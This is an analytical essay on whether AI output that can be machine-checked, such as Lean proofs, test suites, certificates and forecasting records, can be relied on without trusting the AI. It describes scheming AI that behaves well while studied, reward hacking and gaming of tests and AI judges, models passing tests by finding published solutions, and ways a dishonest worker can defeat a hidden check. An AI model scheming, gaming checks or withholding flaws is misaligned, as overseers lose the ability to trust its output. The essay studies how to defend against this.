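# Whether AI skill at checkable work is easier to oversee and trust

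## The argument that checked work needs no trust in the AI

People can check some of an AI system's work without trusting the system. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, and a programmer can run new software against a set of tests. A reader can weigh strategic advice, or an opinion on what a batch of experiments means, but has no comparable test to run on it. This difference is the basis of an argument about AI safety. The argument is that if the check is good, it hardly matters what produced the work, so people can rely on very capable AI for proofs and programs well before anyone knows how to tell whether the AI itself deserves trust.

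Two cases from 2026 show why the argument appeals, and where it might run out.

On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Andreas Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs turn up every year and almost all are wrong. According to Leo Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, written versions of this one ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

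*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities that maintain the Lean language and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day, although nobody can read its 17 million lines in that time. The communities had confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that statement and no other, and that several independent proof checkers accepted it. None of these checks required an opinion about Claude. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland recorded the checkers' running times in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another took three and a quarter minutes on 64.

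In the other case, Anthropic was preparing in the spring to release a model called Claude Opus 4.7, and it asked another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, to review a near-final draft of Opus 4.7's alignment assessment. (Alignment means that a model's aims and conduct match what its developers intend.) According to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary of the release document, the review noted that staff had put the assessment together under time pressure, that questions remained about how far Opus 4.7 recognises when it is being tested, and that there was less evidence from use inside the company than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed with the review.

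No program can check whether a safety assessment has left out anything important. Anyone relying on the review therefore has to judge whether Mythos Preview is competent at this work, whether it is candid, and whether it goes easy on a sibling model. Much depends on such judgements. On 30 November, Lisa Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

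### Six premises

Set out in full, the argument needs six premises. After each comes the title of the section that tests it.

1. A checker exists: something that decides whether to accept the output, be it a proof checker, a test suite, an AI judge or a person. (*Degrees of verifiability, from formal proof to outcomes years later*)
2. Checking is cheaper or more reliable than doing the work. Otherwise the user gains little by handing the work over. (*When checking an answer is cheaper than finding it*)
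3. An output that passes is what the user wanted. (*Formal proofs: what the strongest check leaves open*)
4. That stays true when developers have trained the AI to pass. (*How AI systems pass tests and graders without doing the task*; *Repairing tests and graders, and how long repairs hold*)
5. Checked parts make a checked whole. (*Large software built from steps that each pass*; *Research conclusions built from results that each check out*)
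6. Nothing beyond the output needs overseeing. (*What a correct output does not show*; *Whether good behaviour on checked tasks carries over to judgement tasks*; *Whether people over-trust AI after seeing it succeed on checkable tasks*)

If all six hold for some kind of work, people can rely on AI for that work without trusting the AI.

The Riemann proof makes the third premise look easier to meet than it usually is. Every check works against a specification, an explicit statement of what the output must satisfy. Here the specification is a one-sentence definition in a public library, and experts had vetted it long before the proof existed. Most software has no such specification, only tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper on training AI with imperfect checks, describes evidence of this kind as one-sided. A failed test is evidence that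 the program is wrong, but passing every test means only that none of the failures somebody thought to test for has turned up. A false pass is an output that gets through although it does not do what the user wanted. Much of the dispute about the argument is over how common false passes are and who, or what, looks for them.

### Why AI is strongest where checks exist

The argument matters more because AI is better at checkable work than at other work. This is because developers use the same checks to train the systems. They call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the training signal, or reward, comes from an automatic check of correctness rather than from human or AI opinion.

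The Chinese company DeepSeek described the procedure in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Take one mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes sixteen attempts. A simple program compares each final answer with the known one and gives 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. (For programming problems, a set of tests does this job. DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which cancels out below if all sixteen attempts comply.) The training software then scores each attempt against its own group:

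$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the other attempts. Suppose four of the sixteen are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The software then adjusts the model to make the text of the right attempts, including the reasoning, more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far a single step can move the model. If all sixteen are right or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

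DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 problems each, producing about 5.3 million marked answers. A person marking one answer a minute without sleep would need about ten years. Over the run, the model's accuracy on a 2024 American competition for strong high school math students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate.

The same model remained weak at writing and open-ended questions. To improve those skills, DeepSeek had to train additional networks to predict which responses people would prefer. It used their predictions as a reward only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure in a way its designer did not intend. This risk limited how long DeepSeek could train those skills, whereas only its budget limited training on the checkable ones.

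The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned this pattern into a rule: how easy it is to train AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Anything both solvable and easy to verify will, he expects, fall to AI. He breaks "verifiable" into five conditions:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
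- many checks can run at the same time;
- the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- it is possible to rank solutions to the same problem, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

A sudoku does well on most of these. A new diet does badly, since anyone can invent one quickly but finding out whether it helps people takes years. Wei predicts a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at the rest.

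"Law" is a strong word for Wei's rule. His main support is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, but he notes that a benchmark would struggle to become popular unless it met the first four conditions. Hard-to-verify tasks therefore barely appear in the record, which makes it a poor basis for comparison. The DeepSeek result is better evidence because it includes both kinds of task. The rule is also only about capability. It predicts where AI will be good at passing checks, but whether work that passes is safe to rely on depends on his fourth condition, which restates the third premise. One of his examples shows how easy it is to overlook this distinction. He writes that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the photos load, but that doesn't show whether the site leaks passwords.

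### Checking the work and checking the worker

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways to decide whether to accept a piece of work. People can evaluate the work itself (an output check) or whatever produced it (a process check). A physicist can read a string theory textbook and test its claims, while most other people would look at the professors' reputations and the peer review.

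When people judge a piece of work, they often rely on assumptions about who produced it without noticing. In Carlsmith's example, a detective believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, which assumes that Bob could not invent so much consistent detail. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be weak evidence. Carlsmith makes a similar point about an employer reviewing an employee's code. The review may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but still miss a bug that the employee deliberately hid. In that case, the employer also needs some reason to think that the employee is not hiding any.

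The sixth premise is, in effect, that checking the output is enough on its own when work is checkable. The employer's case shows that the check must then be strong enough to catch planted errors as well as accidental ones. A sound proof checker meets this standard because an invalid step is invalid whether or not it was deliberate, but a code review usually doesn't.

Whether a check that strong is possible depends on the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a scale from crisp to fuzzy tasks, taken from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks, such as drawing out the implications of a research paper, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

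Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People readily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is difficult to specify exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about a narrower group of fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong and not merely divided. They call these hard-to-supervise tasks. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carried light waves, but it did not exist. Adding reviewers helps when they err in different directions, but when they all err in the same direction, it only makes the mistake look better supported.

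Bowkis and colleagues put the question of whether a model is safe to release in this last group. Developers cannot give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and then watch what it does. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and somebody has to judge how much those results apply to the powerful model. Physicists abandoned the aether because later experiments exposed the error, but an overoptimistic safety assessment may lead to a model's release before anything exposes the mistake.

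Tasks are harder to place on the scale in real projects. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task in theory, but an AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour also decides which behaviours to look for, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and how to present its findings.

### The case at full strength

The argument's main strength is that it does not require knowing the AI's motives. In November, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the independent checkers without assuming good faith. They used an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the result. The test would have been the same whether the author was honest, careless or hostile.

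In a process check, people can study how an AI behaves on tasks they can judge and infer how it will behave on tasks they cannot. Carlsmith thinks this could be very powerful, but says it does not work on an AI that schemes, meaning one that covertly pursues its own ends, because such an AI can behave well while people study it. He thinks people would probably need strong output checks in particular to get good research out of a scheming AI. Output checks are therefore more valuable the more one distrusts the AI.

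Checked work still requires trust in the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for a passed check to be reliable. This is a large improvement over trusting the AI. Lean rests on a small core program, and in *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers that the community used on the Riemann proof, counts 36 checkers now in a public collection. Different people wrote them, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the rest. By contrast, nobody fully understands any large AI model, and a new one arrives every few months. Anyone who doubts the result can also repeat the check with the files and commands that Sutherland posted. The fastest run takes under four minutes on a machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory.

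Mathematicians already work this way with one another. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that mathematicians love it most for letting them collaborate with people they have never met. They can treat an AI like any other stranger, and its code may even be easier to deal with than a stranger's prose proof. Torres records that in the same week as Alpöge's release, a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared online, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it. The 17 million lines of code were certified in a day, although no one understood them.

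The way models are trained also supports the argument. When a neural network is trained to judge the quality of a model's work, the model can find and exploit the judge's quirks, which is why DeepSeek chose not to use one for reasoning tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, says the main advantage of verifiable rewards is that they don't need such a judge. It names only one remaining way for training to fail, which is that the model finds outputs that pass the check without being correct. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that one known weakness, in a place where engineers can look for it, is better than an unknown number of them inside a neural network.

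Defenders of the argument also need not accept that it applies only to crisp tasks. Carlsmith's plan is to first automate the safety research that experiments or formal methods can check, then use that automated labour to build better ways of judging the rest. Leike, who works at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved*. He writes that many parts of alignment research already have a numerical measure. For the alignment of released models, this measure comes from automated auditing, in which one AI tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model and another AI judges the transcript. He calls it very imperfect but the best measure available. He also admits that his team spent much of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and does not really know why. Bowkis and colleagues would add that somebody still has to decide how well an alignment score reflects actual alignment,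 a judgement they class as hard to supervise.

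## When checking an answer is cheaper than finding it

Mathematicians have looked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and a computer can check one in minutes. If every task were like that, checking an AI's work would always take far less effort than doing the work yourself. Many people expect most tasks to be at least a little easier to check than to do. When they give a reason, they often cite a class of problems that computer scientists call NP.

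### What NP shows

Suppose a hospital has 100 yes-or-no decisions to make about next month's rota, and a long list of rules that each tie three of the decisions together, such as "Ahmed works on Monday, or Beth works on Tuesday, or the clinic closes on Wednesday." The hospital wants to know whether any set of decisions satisfies every rule. If someone proposes one, a clerk can check it against the list in an afternoon. Finding one by trying every combination could take far longer, because there are 2^100 of them. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

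Logicians call this problem 3-SAT. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a cleverer method from 1985 whose running time grows as 1.618^n, where n is the number of decisions. That brings the 40 trillion years down to about 25,000, multiplied by the length of the list. (These are worst cases. Software solves many real rotas of this size in moments.)

3-SAT belongs to NP, which is roughly the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given such evidence. No one knows whether the two classes are the same. A quick method for solving 3-SAT would prove that they are, because it would yield a quick method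 for every other problem in NP.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find, but nobody had published a proof as of 28 November (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that they differ at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He had lowered it from 97% to 95% in the autumn, after OpenAI and Anthropic disproved a stronger conjecture, that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The new methods haven't made practical problems such as scheduling easier. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to trying every combination on any input that would fit in a computer's memory.

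NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some of these problems are hard to solve. It would not show how many of the tasks people care about have easily checked answers. Even in the hospital's problem, the clerk can easily check an answer only if it is a proposed rota, by comparing it with the list of rules. If a consultant reports that no rota satisfies the rules, the clerk has no rota to check, and nobody knows of a form of evidence that would always be short enough to check.

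### A cheap check on a matrix product

Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying them makes up most of the arithmetic inside an AI model. Suppose a worker receives two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, and returns a third, C, as their product. The standard method taught in school takes 1,000 multiplications for each of C's million entries, or a billion in all. Checking C by repeating this method would take as much arithmetic as computing it did.

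The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a cheaper way in 1977. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list r of zeros and ones, and then tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

One check computes B times r, A times the result, and C times r. Each step multiplies a matrix by a single list, which takes a million multiplications, so the check takes about 3 million, or 0.3% of the work of multiplying A by B.

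If C is right, the two sides always agree (assuming exact arithmetic, with no rounding). If C is wrong, they disagree at least half the time. To see why, let D = AB − C be the matrix of errors. At least one of its entries is not zero, say the one in row i and column j. In row i, the two sides of the test differ by

$$(Dr)_i = d_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}\,r_k$$

Once every coin except the jth has landed, the sum on the right is fixed. Changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 shifts the total by $d_{ij}$, which is not zero, so at most one of the two outcomes can make the total zero and hide the error. A wrong product therefore passes a check with probability at most 1/2. Twenty checks with fresh coins reduce this to 2^-20, about one in a million. They take 60 million multiplications, 6% of the work of computing the product.

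The guarantee holds for a malicious worker too, but only if the worker commits to C before the coins land. Take a small example:

$$AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix} \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 21 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}$$

A worker who knows that r will be (1, 1) can add 1 to one entry of the correct product and subtract 1 from its neighbour in the same row. Multiplying the correct product or the altered one by (1, 1) gives (41, 93), so the false product passes every time. Either (1, 0) or (0, 1) would have exposed it.

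A dishonest worker who knows all twenty lists in advance can cheat almost as freely as if there were only one. Each list puts a single linear condition on each row of errors, and a row has 1,000 entries, so the worker can still alter every row in at least 980 independent directions without being caught.

Even if the list never leaks, the worker can reconstruct it if the checker reuses the same r for every job, just by learning which products passed. The worker takes a correct product and changes one entry in column j. If the product still passes, $r_j$ is 0, and if it fails, $r_j$ is 1. After 1,000 such trials the worker knows the whole list. Developers who hide some of their tests from an AI system are protecting the same kind of secret.

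For decades many researchers thought a better method could make multiplying two matrices take about as little work as checking the product. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the number of operations from n^3 to about n^2.81. Later methods reduced it further, and researchers expected the limit to be close to n^2, the rate at which the work in Freivalds' check grows. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives the bound for each size: any method built from ordinary arithmetic needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. So for large enough matrices, checking a product takes fewer operations than any such method needs to compute it. At 1,000 by 1,000 the proved minimum is only about 2.8 million, slightly fewer than one check takes, so the bound doesn't guarantee a gap at that size,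 and the gap users see is between the check and the methods known so far.

### Answers that come with evidence

Freivalds' check is an early example of what Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), called a program checker. A program checker checks one answer at a time, and may run the program on other inputs to see whether its answers are consistent. It must almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always reject if the answer being checked is wrong. Blum and Kannan also required the checker's own work to take much less time than the program's. This rules out using a second copy of the program, which would have the same bug, as the checker.

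Another approach is to ask the worker for more. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer describe programs that return a witness with each answer, meaning a piece of evidence that makes the answer easy to check. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It is easy to confirm that 21 divides both, but there might be a larger number that does too. So the program also returns the pair −3 and 7, because

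$$-3 \times 1071 + 7 \times 462 = 21$$

Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, which equals 21, so it cannot be larger than 21. The user doesn't need to know how the program found the answer.

A witness can also show that the answer is "no". Suppose a program tries to split a group into two teams with no rivals on the same team. It can prove success by returning the teams. It can prove failure by returning a ring of an odd number of people in which each person is a rival of the next. Neighbours in the ring would have to be on opposite teams, which is impossible when the number is odd. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook lists more such cases, including certificates that a number is prime and certificates that a solution to certain planning problems is the best possible. A phone could verify a solution found by a large computer.

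With a witness of this kind, the checking method doesn't need to be secret, because a worker who knows exactly what the checker will do still cannot produce a valid witness for a wrong answer. The overseer has to trust only a short checking program and the mathematical argument that a valid witness implies a right answer.

For some answers, nobody knows of a proof short enough to read. Interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced in 1985, let the checker ask questions instead. Suppose a powerful but untrusted "prover" claims that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one by a coin toss, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess,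 and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. By 1990 theorists had extended the method far beyond NP. For example, a prover can convince a checker of the exact number of staff rotas that satisfy a hospital's rules, though the prover may need an enormous amount of computing power. Proposals for debate between AI systems grew out of this theory.

### Work that is easier to do than to check

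The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a counterexample to the idea that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever. One line that prints "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that people who delegate work don't have to judge every possible submission. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can ask for a taller one if the pile they get is too close to six inches to judge without precision instruments. If Christiano asked for a program that halts and got one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, he would send it back. This seems right in cases like these, since a worker who can write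 a program that halts can also write one that obviously halts, or attach a proof.

Quick checking also gives the worker more attempts, and each wrong attempt is another chance of a false pass. Twenty rounds of Freivalds' check will pass a wrong matrix product with a probability of at most about one in a million. Across a million wrong products, the chance that at least one passes is up to 61%. Forty rounds reduce that chance to about one in a million. A human reviewer who misses one planted flaw in a hundred has no comparable way to reduce that rate.

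Wentworth answered Christiano that a worker might be looking for exactly the cases that fool both the user and the checker. The user wouldn't send these back, because they don't look doubtful. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he argued, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that if including an error carried the same penalty, nobody would be competent to write papers either.

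The two of them are comparing different things, and a little notation helps to show it. Delegating a task and checking the result is better than doing it oneself when

$$v + qL < d + pL$$

Checking an answer takes effort v, and doing the work takes effort d. Accepted work has probability q of containing a serious flaw, the user's own work has probability p, and such a flaw causes a loss L. When L is small, the option that takes less effort is better, but when L is enormous, v and d hardly matter compared with the difference between q and p. A check that takes a thousandth of the effort of doing the work is then no use if it lets through more flaws than the user would have made.

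Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argues that q is high almost everywhere. He expects that research into any one of the objects in his house, such as the keyboard, the carpet or the refrigerator, would usually turn up faults that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects alignment research that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

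Rohin Shah, who defends Christiano's view, objected that Wentworth had argued that checking is hard (q is large), when the claim was only that checking is easier than doing (q is smaller than p). Hidden faults in a refrigerator count against that claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Shah made a similar point about AI systems somewhat smarter than people. If people have aligned those systems, using them improves the odds of aligning the next ones, and if people have failed, more research by humans alone probably wouldn't have changed much.

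Shah's reply works well for refrigerators, but for AI safety it depends on his stated assumption that the pace of AI progress is fixed. If developers can wait, as Anthropic has now chosen to do with general releases, a user who cannot get q low enough has the option of waiting as well as that of doing the work unaided. When L is large, that user needs a check that is good in absolute terms, not just easier than doing the work.

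Some of Wentworth's other examples don't fit the comparison. In one, a hundred workers each build one part of an expensive product, which fails on its only launch. The worker who built the backup yellow connector can't tell, even afterwards, whether that part was to blame. In another, someone building an app pays a contractor for a large chunk of code. Formal tools can in principle verify that the code does what the customer wants, but stating that in a formal language can take as much work as writing the code. In a third, a buyer wants the refrigerator that best serves their long-term values, but no one can write down the condition it must meet. One reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that this last problem hasn't yet been stated as a computation. Counting the hospital's valid rotas is hard, but anyone can describe a slow way to do it. The refrigerator problem has no specification to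 check against, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help.

Christiano's best argument is about software security. He concedes that it is much harder to establish that arbitrary code is secure than to write secure code, because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere and the defender has to look everywhere. But once somebody points to a flaw, others can usually confirm it quickly, if necessary by carrying out the attack. He had looked at entries from a contest for code that hides malicious behaviour in plain sight, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them. So AI systems could search for flaws, and people would only have to confirm what the systems found. This helps a great deal with the flaws that the AI reports. But once the AI stops reporting flaws, the user still has to decide whether the code is secure or the AI has missed or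 withheld something, and no demonstration can settle that.

### The price of rejecting whatever is unclear

Checking an answer is provably quick and reliable when someone has stated the question exactly and the worker either supplies evidence that no wrong answer could have, or commits to an answer before the checker picks a random test. For large matrix products, it is proven that finding the answer takes more computation than checking it; for 3-SAT, this is a conjecture. In code review, peer review and shopping, people believe checking is easier because of their experience with work by others who mostly weren't trying to hide flaws from them, in settings where they could survive missing one. That belief is false when a user has to judge whatever arrives, without evidence, and needs it to have no flaws of a particular kind.

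Engineers often make checking easier than finding again by restricting what they accept. It is hard to check that an arbitrary piece of HTML, the code behind web pages, is harmless, so most websites let visitors post only in a simple format, with links, bold text and not much else. This limits what visitors can express, but the loss matters little in a comment section.

In mathematics, a rule of sending back whatever the reader cannot follow could have meant a very large loss. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost none of the proofs seemed to have been understood by any human yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for as long as he had known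 her. She told him that the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics and that much of it was unclear, so the rule would have sent it back.

The proof had a Lean certificate, so a computer could check what Moshkovitz could not yet follow. Some of the other results had no certificate. According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three uncertified manuscripts in algebraic geometry that month because of a sign error. A user can reject everything unclear about a theorem and lose little, provided the AI can do the extra work of making its proof machine-checkable. Nobody has a way to do this for strategic advice or a safety assessment. A user who rejected everything unclear in those areas would keep only the advice simple enough to follow in full, and might lose the most valuable advice.

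## Degrees of verifiability, from formal proof to outcomes years later

Most work is harder to verify than a theorem with a machine-checked proof and easier to verify than a judgement that a model is safe to release. Carlsmith sorts alignment research into three grades. For some of it, people only have to watch whether a number goes up. Some is ordinary experimental science, which he thinks humanity has a good record of evaluating. The rest is conceptual, and people can do little to check it except think about it.

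Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, applied a finer scale to the whole American economy. They had an AI model rate 17,951 job tasks from 1, where only rare experts can judge the work and they disagree, to 10, where a program can judge it conclusively. Among the 10,045 tasks that needed no physical labour, the average was 5.2, and at least half scored between 3 and 7. The ratings are one model's opinion, and they allow for five years of progress in checking methods, so the exact figures don't mean much. But most of these tasks don't fit a simple division into checkable and uncheckable work.

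The table sets out eight kinds of check, roughly from those that leave least to judgement and luck to those that leave most.

| Check | What it covers | Trusted base | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step from the axioms to a stated theorem | The proof checker and the formal statement | Little to run, often a lot to write | Seconds to hours | The statement is not what the user meant |
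| Exact answer or certificate | The answer, against a key or the evidence that comes with it | The key, or a short program and the mathematics behind it | Almost nothing | Usually under a second | The key is wrong, or a lucky guess matches it |
| Test suite | A program's behaviour in chosen cases | The tests, and a barrier that stops the AI from reaching them | Little to run, more to write | Seconds to hours | A failure nobody thought to test for |
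| AI judge with a rubric | The work, against a written list of criteria | The list, the judging model and its access to the work | Cents to dollars | Minutes | A misjudged criterion, or one missing from the list |
| Expert review | The work, against what the expert knows | The experts' competence, attention and independence | Hours of skilled labour | Days to months | A missed flaw, or a mistake all the experts share |
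| Outcome soon after | What happened | The measurement | From almost nothing to the price of an experiment | Days to months | Luck that looks like skill |
| Outcome years later | What happened, after much else has changed | The measurement, and a comparison that isolates the cause | High, often for a single case | Years to decades | Credit to the wrong cause, or a verdict too late to use |
| Outcome nobody can safely test | Only substitutes, such as weaker models or simulations | The argument that the substitute resembles the real case | Varies | No safe wait ends in a decisive result | The substitute behaves differently from the real thing |

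### Tests, AI judges and experts

The table's order is only rough, because a careless check from an upper row can be worse than a careful one from a lower row. *SCALECUA* (2026), a paper on training AI to operate a computer, automatically generated tasks such as changing the style of all the text in a document, each with a short program to check whether the AI had succeeded. When human experts reviewed 160 attempts, they agreed with the programs on only 82.5%.

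AI judges can do about as well on harder material. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI judging systems on AI work from 24 investment-banking tasks, of a kind that takes a junior banker about five hours. Each task had a rubric of about 100 yes-or-no criteria. Two practising bankers judged the work on every criterion, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The AI systems misjudged between 9.2% and 18.5% of the criteria. The most accurate system made about nine mistakes per task and cost about 41 cents per task.

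The two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria. Each criterion was a yes-or-no question, so one banker was wrong in every disagreement. On average, each was therefore wrong on about 4% of the criteria, plus any that both got wrong. The best AI judge therefore made at most two or three times as many mistakes as a professional. Its error rate was 4.8% when it only had to confirm that a number matched its source, 15.4% when it had to trace a figure across several files, and 16.1% on visual presentation.

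These figures don't establish which check is better overall, because judging a whole attempt is different from judging one criterion out of a hundred. They also exclude anything the rubric's author forgot to include.

### Cheap, faithful and hard to game

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen AI team proposes three qualities for comparing checkers. A checker is scalable if developers can run it cheaply enough for training. It is faithful to the extent that its verdict reflects everything the user wanted. It is robust if its verdicts stay reliable on unusual or hostile inputs and while a model trains against it.

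The team argues that most checkers have only two of three qualities: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Software tests are scalable and fairly robust, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. AI judges are scalable and faithful, but a model can learn to exploit them as it gets stronger. Expert review is faithful and robust, but there are never enough experts.

Formal proof is an exception when the theorem itself is what the user wants. Checking the Riemann proof took minutes, the formal statement was the question mathematicians had asked, and clever wording could not have made a false proof pass. Freivalds' check on a matrix product also has all three qualities. The Qwen team was writing about software and said "most", so these cases don't refute its claim. They show that the three qualities can occur together when users can specify everything they want. *Benchmarking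 at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) notes that many important tasks are hard to specify completely.

Other rows of the table have fewer than two. "Fairly robust" overstates the robustness of tests, since the team's own models learned to pass them by looking up published solutions. Expert review is faithful only when the experts know what good work looks like. They don't know this on the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, and a persuasive AI could exploit their shared mistake.

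Real outcomes fit the scheme least well. The vote on a law is a completely faithful check on a forecast of whether it will pass, and an AI that cannot influence the vote cannot game it. But the vote may be a year away, and one correct forecast could be luck. The three qualities also don't cover whether a check is safe to run.

### How long a track record takes

Suppose one forecaster is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and another on 60%. Anyone who acts on their advice would want to know who is better, but 20 questions may not be enough to tell. Over that many questions, the weaker forecaster has about a one-in-four chance of matching or beating the stronger one's average of 14 correct answers.

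A longer record separates them. By the usual standards, someone whose true rate is 60% should have only a 5% chance of a record that looks significantly different from that, and someone whose true rate is 70% should have an 80% chance of standing out. The number of questions this takes is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4} + 0.84\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3}}{0.7 - 0.6}\right)^2 \approx 180$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two standards. At 20 questions a year, this takes nine years. It also treats the 60% as a known benchmark. If the user has to measure both forecasters separately, each needs about 356 questions, or nearly 18 years. And the questions must be independent: 20 questions about one election may be worth only a few.

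Forecasters usually give probabilities, and scoring those uses more information than counting right answers. It is still hard to compare forecasters' skill using a small number of questions. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, compared a forecaster who always knows the true probability with others who make random errors. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the result was statistically significant less than half the time.

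In real tournaments too, a season of questions can reveal a large difference in skill but leaves small ones undecided. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by a statistically significant 20 points per question. In the summer of 2026 they led by 0.26 points, and if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time.

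A record that takes nine years to build is even less practical for an AI system, because developers will have replaced the system long before the record is complete. However, an AI can answer far more questions than a person, if enough questions exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have shown exceptional accuracy. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a new system gets a preliminary rank after 225 questions built from public data, such as share prices, have resolved, which usually takes about ten days. Nobody could write 225 independent questions about whether pension reforms work and have the answers that quickly. The human results also take longer to update. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the comparison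 extrapolates from those.

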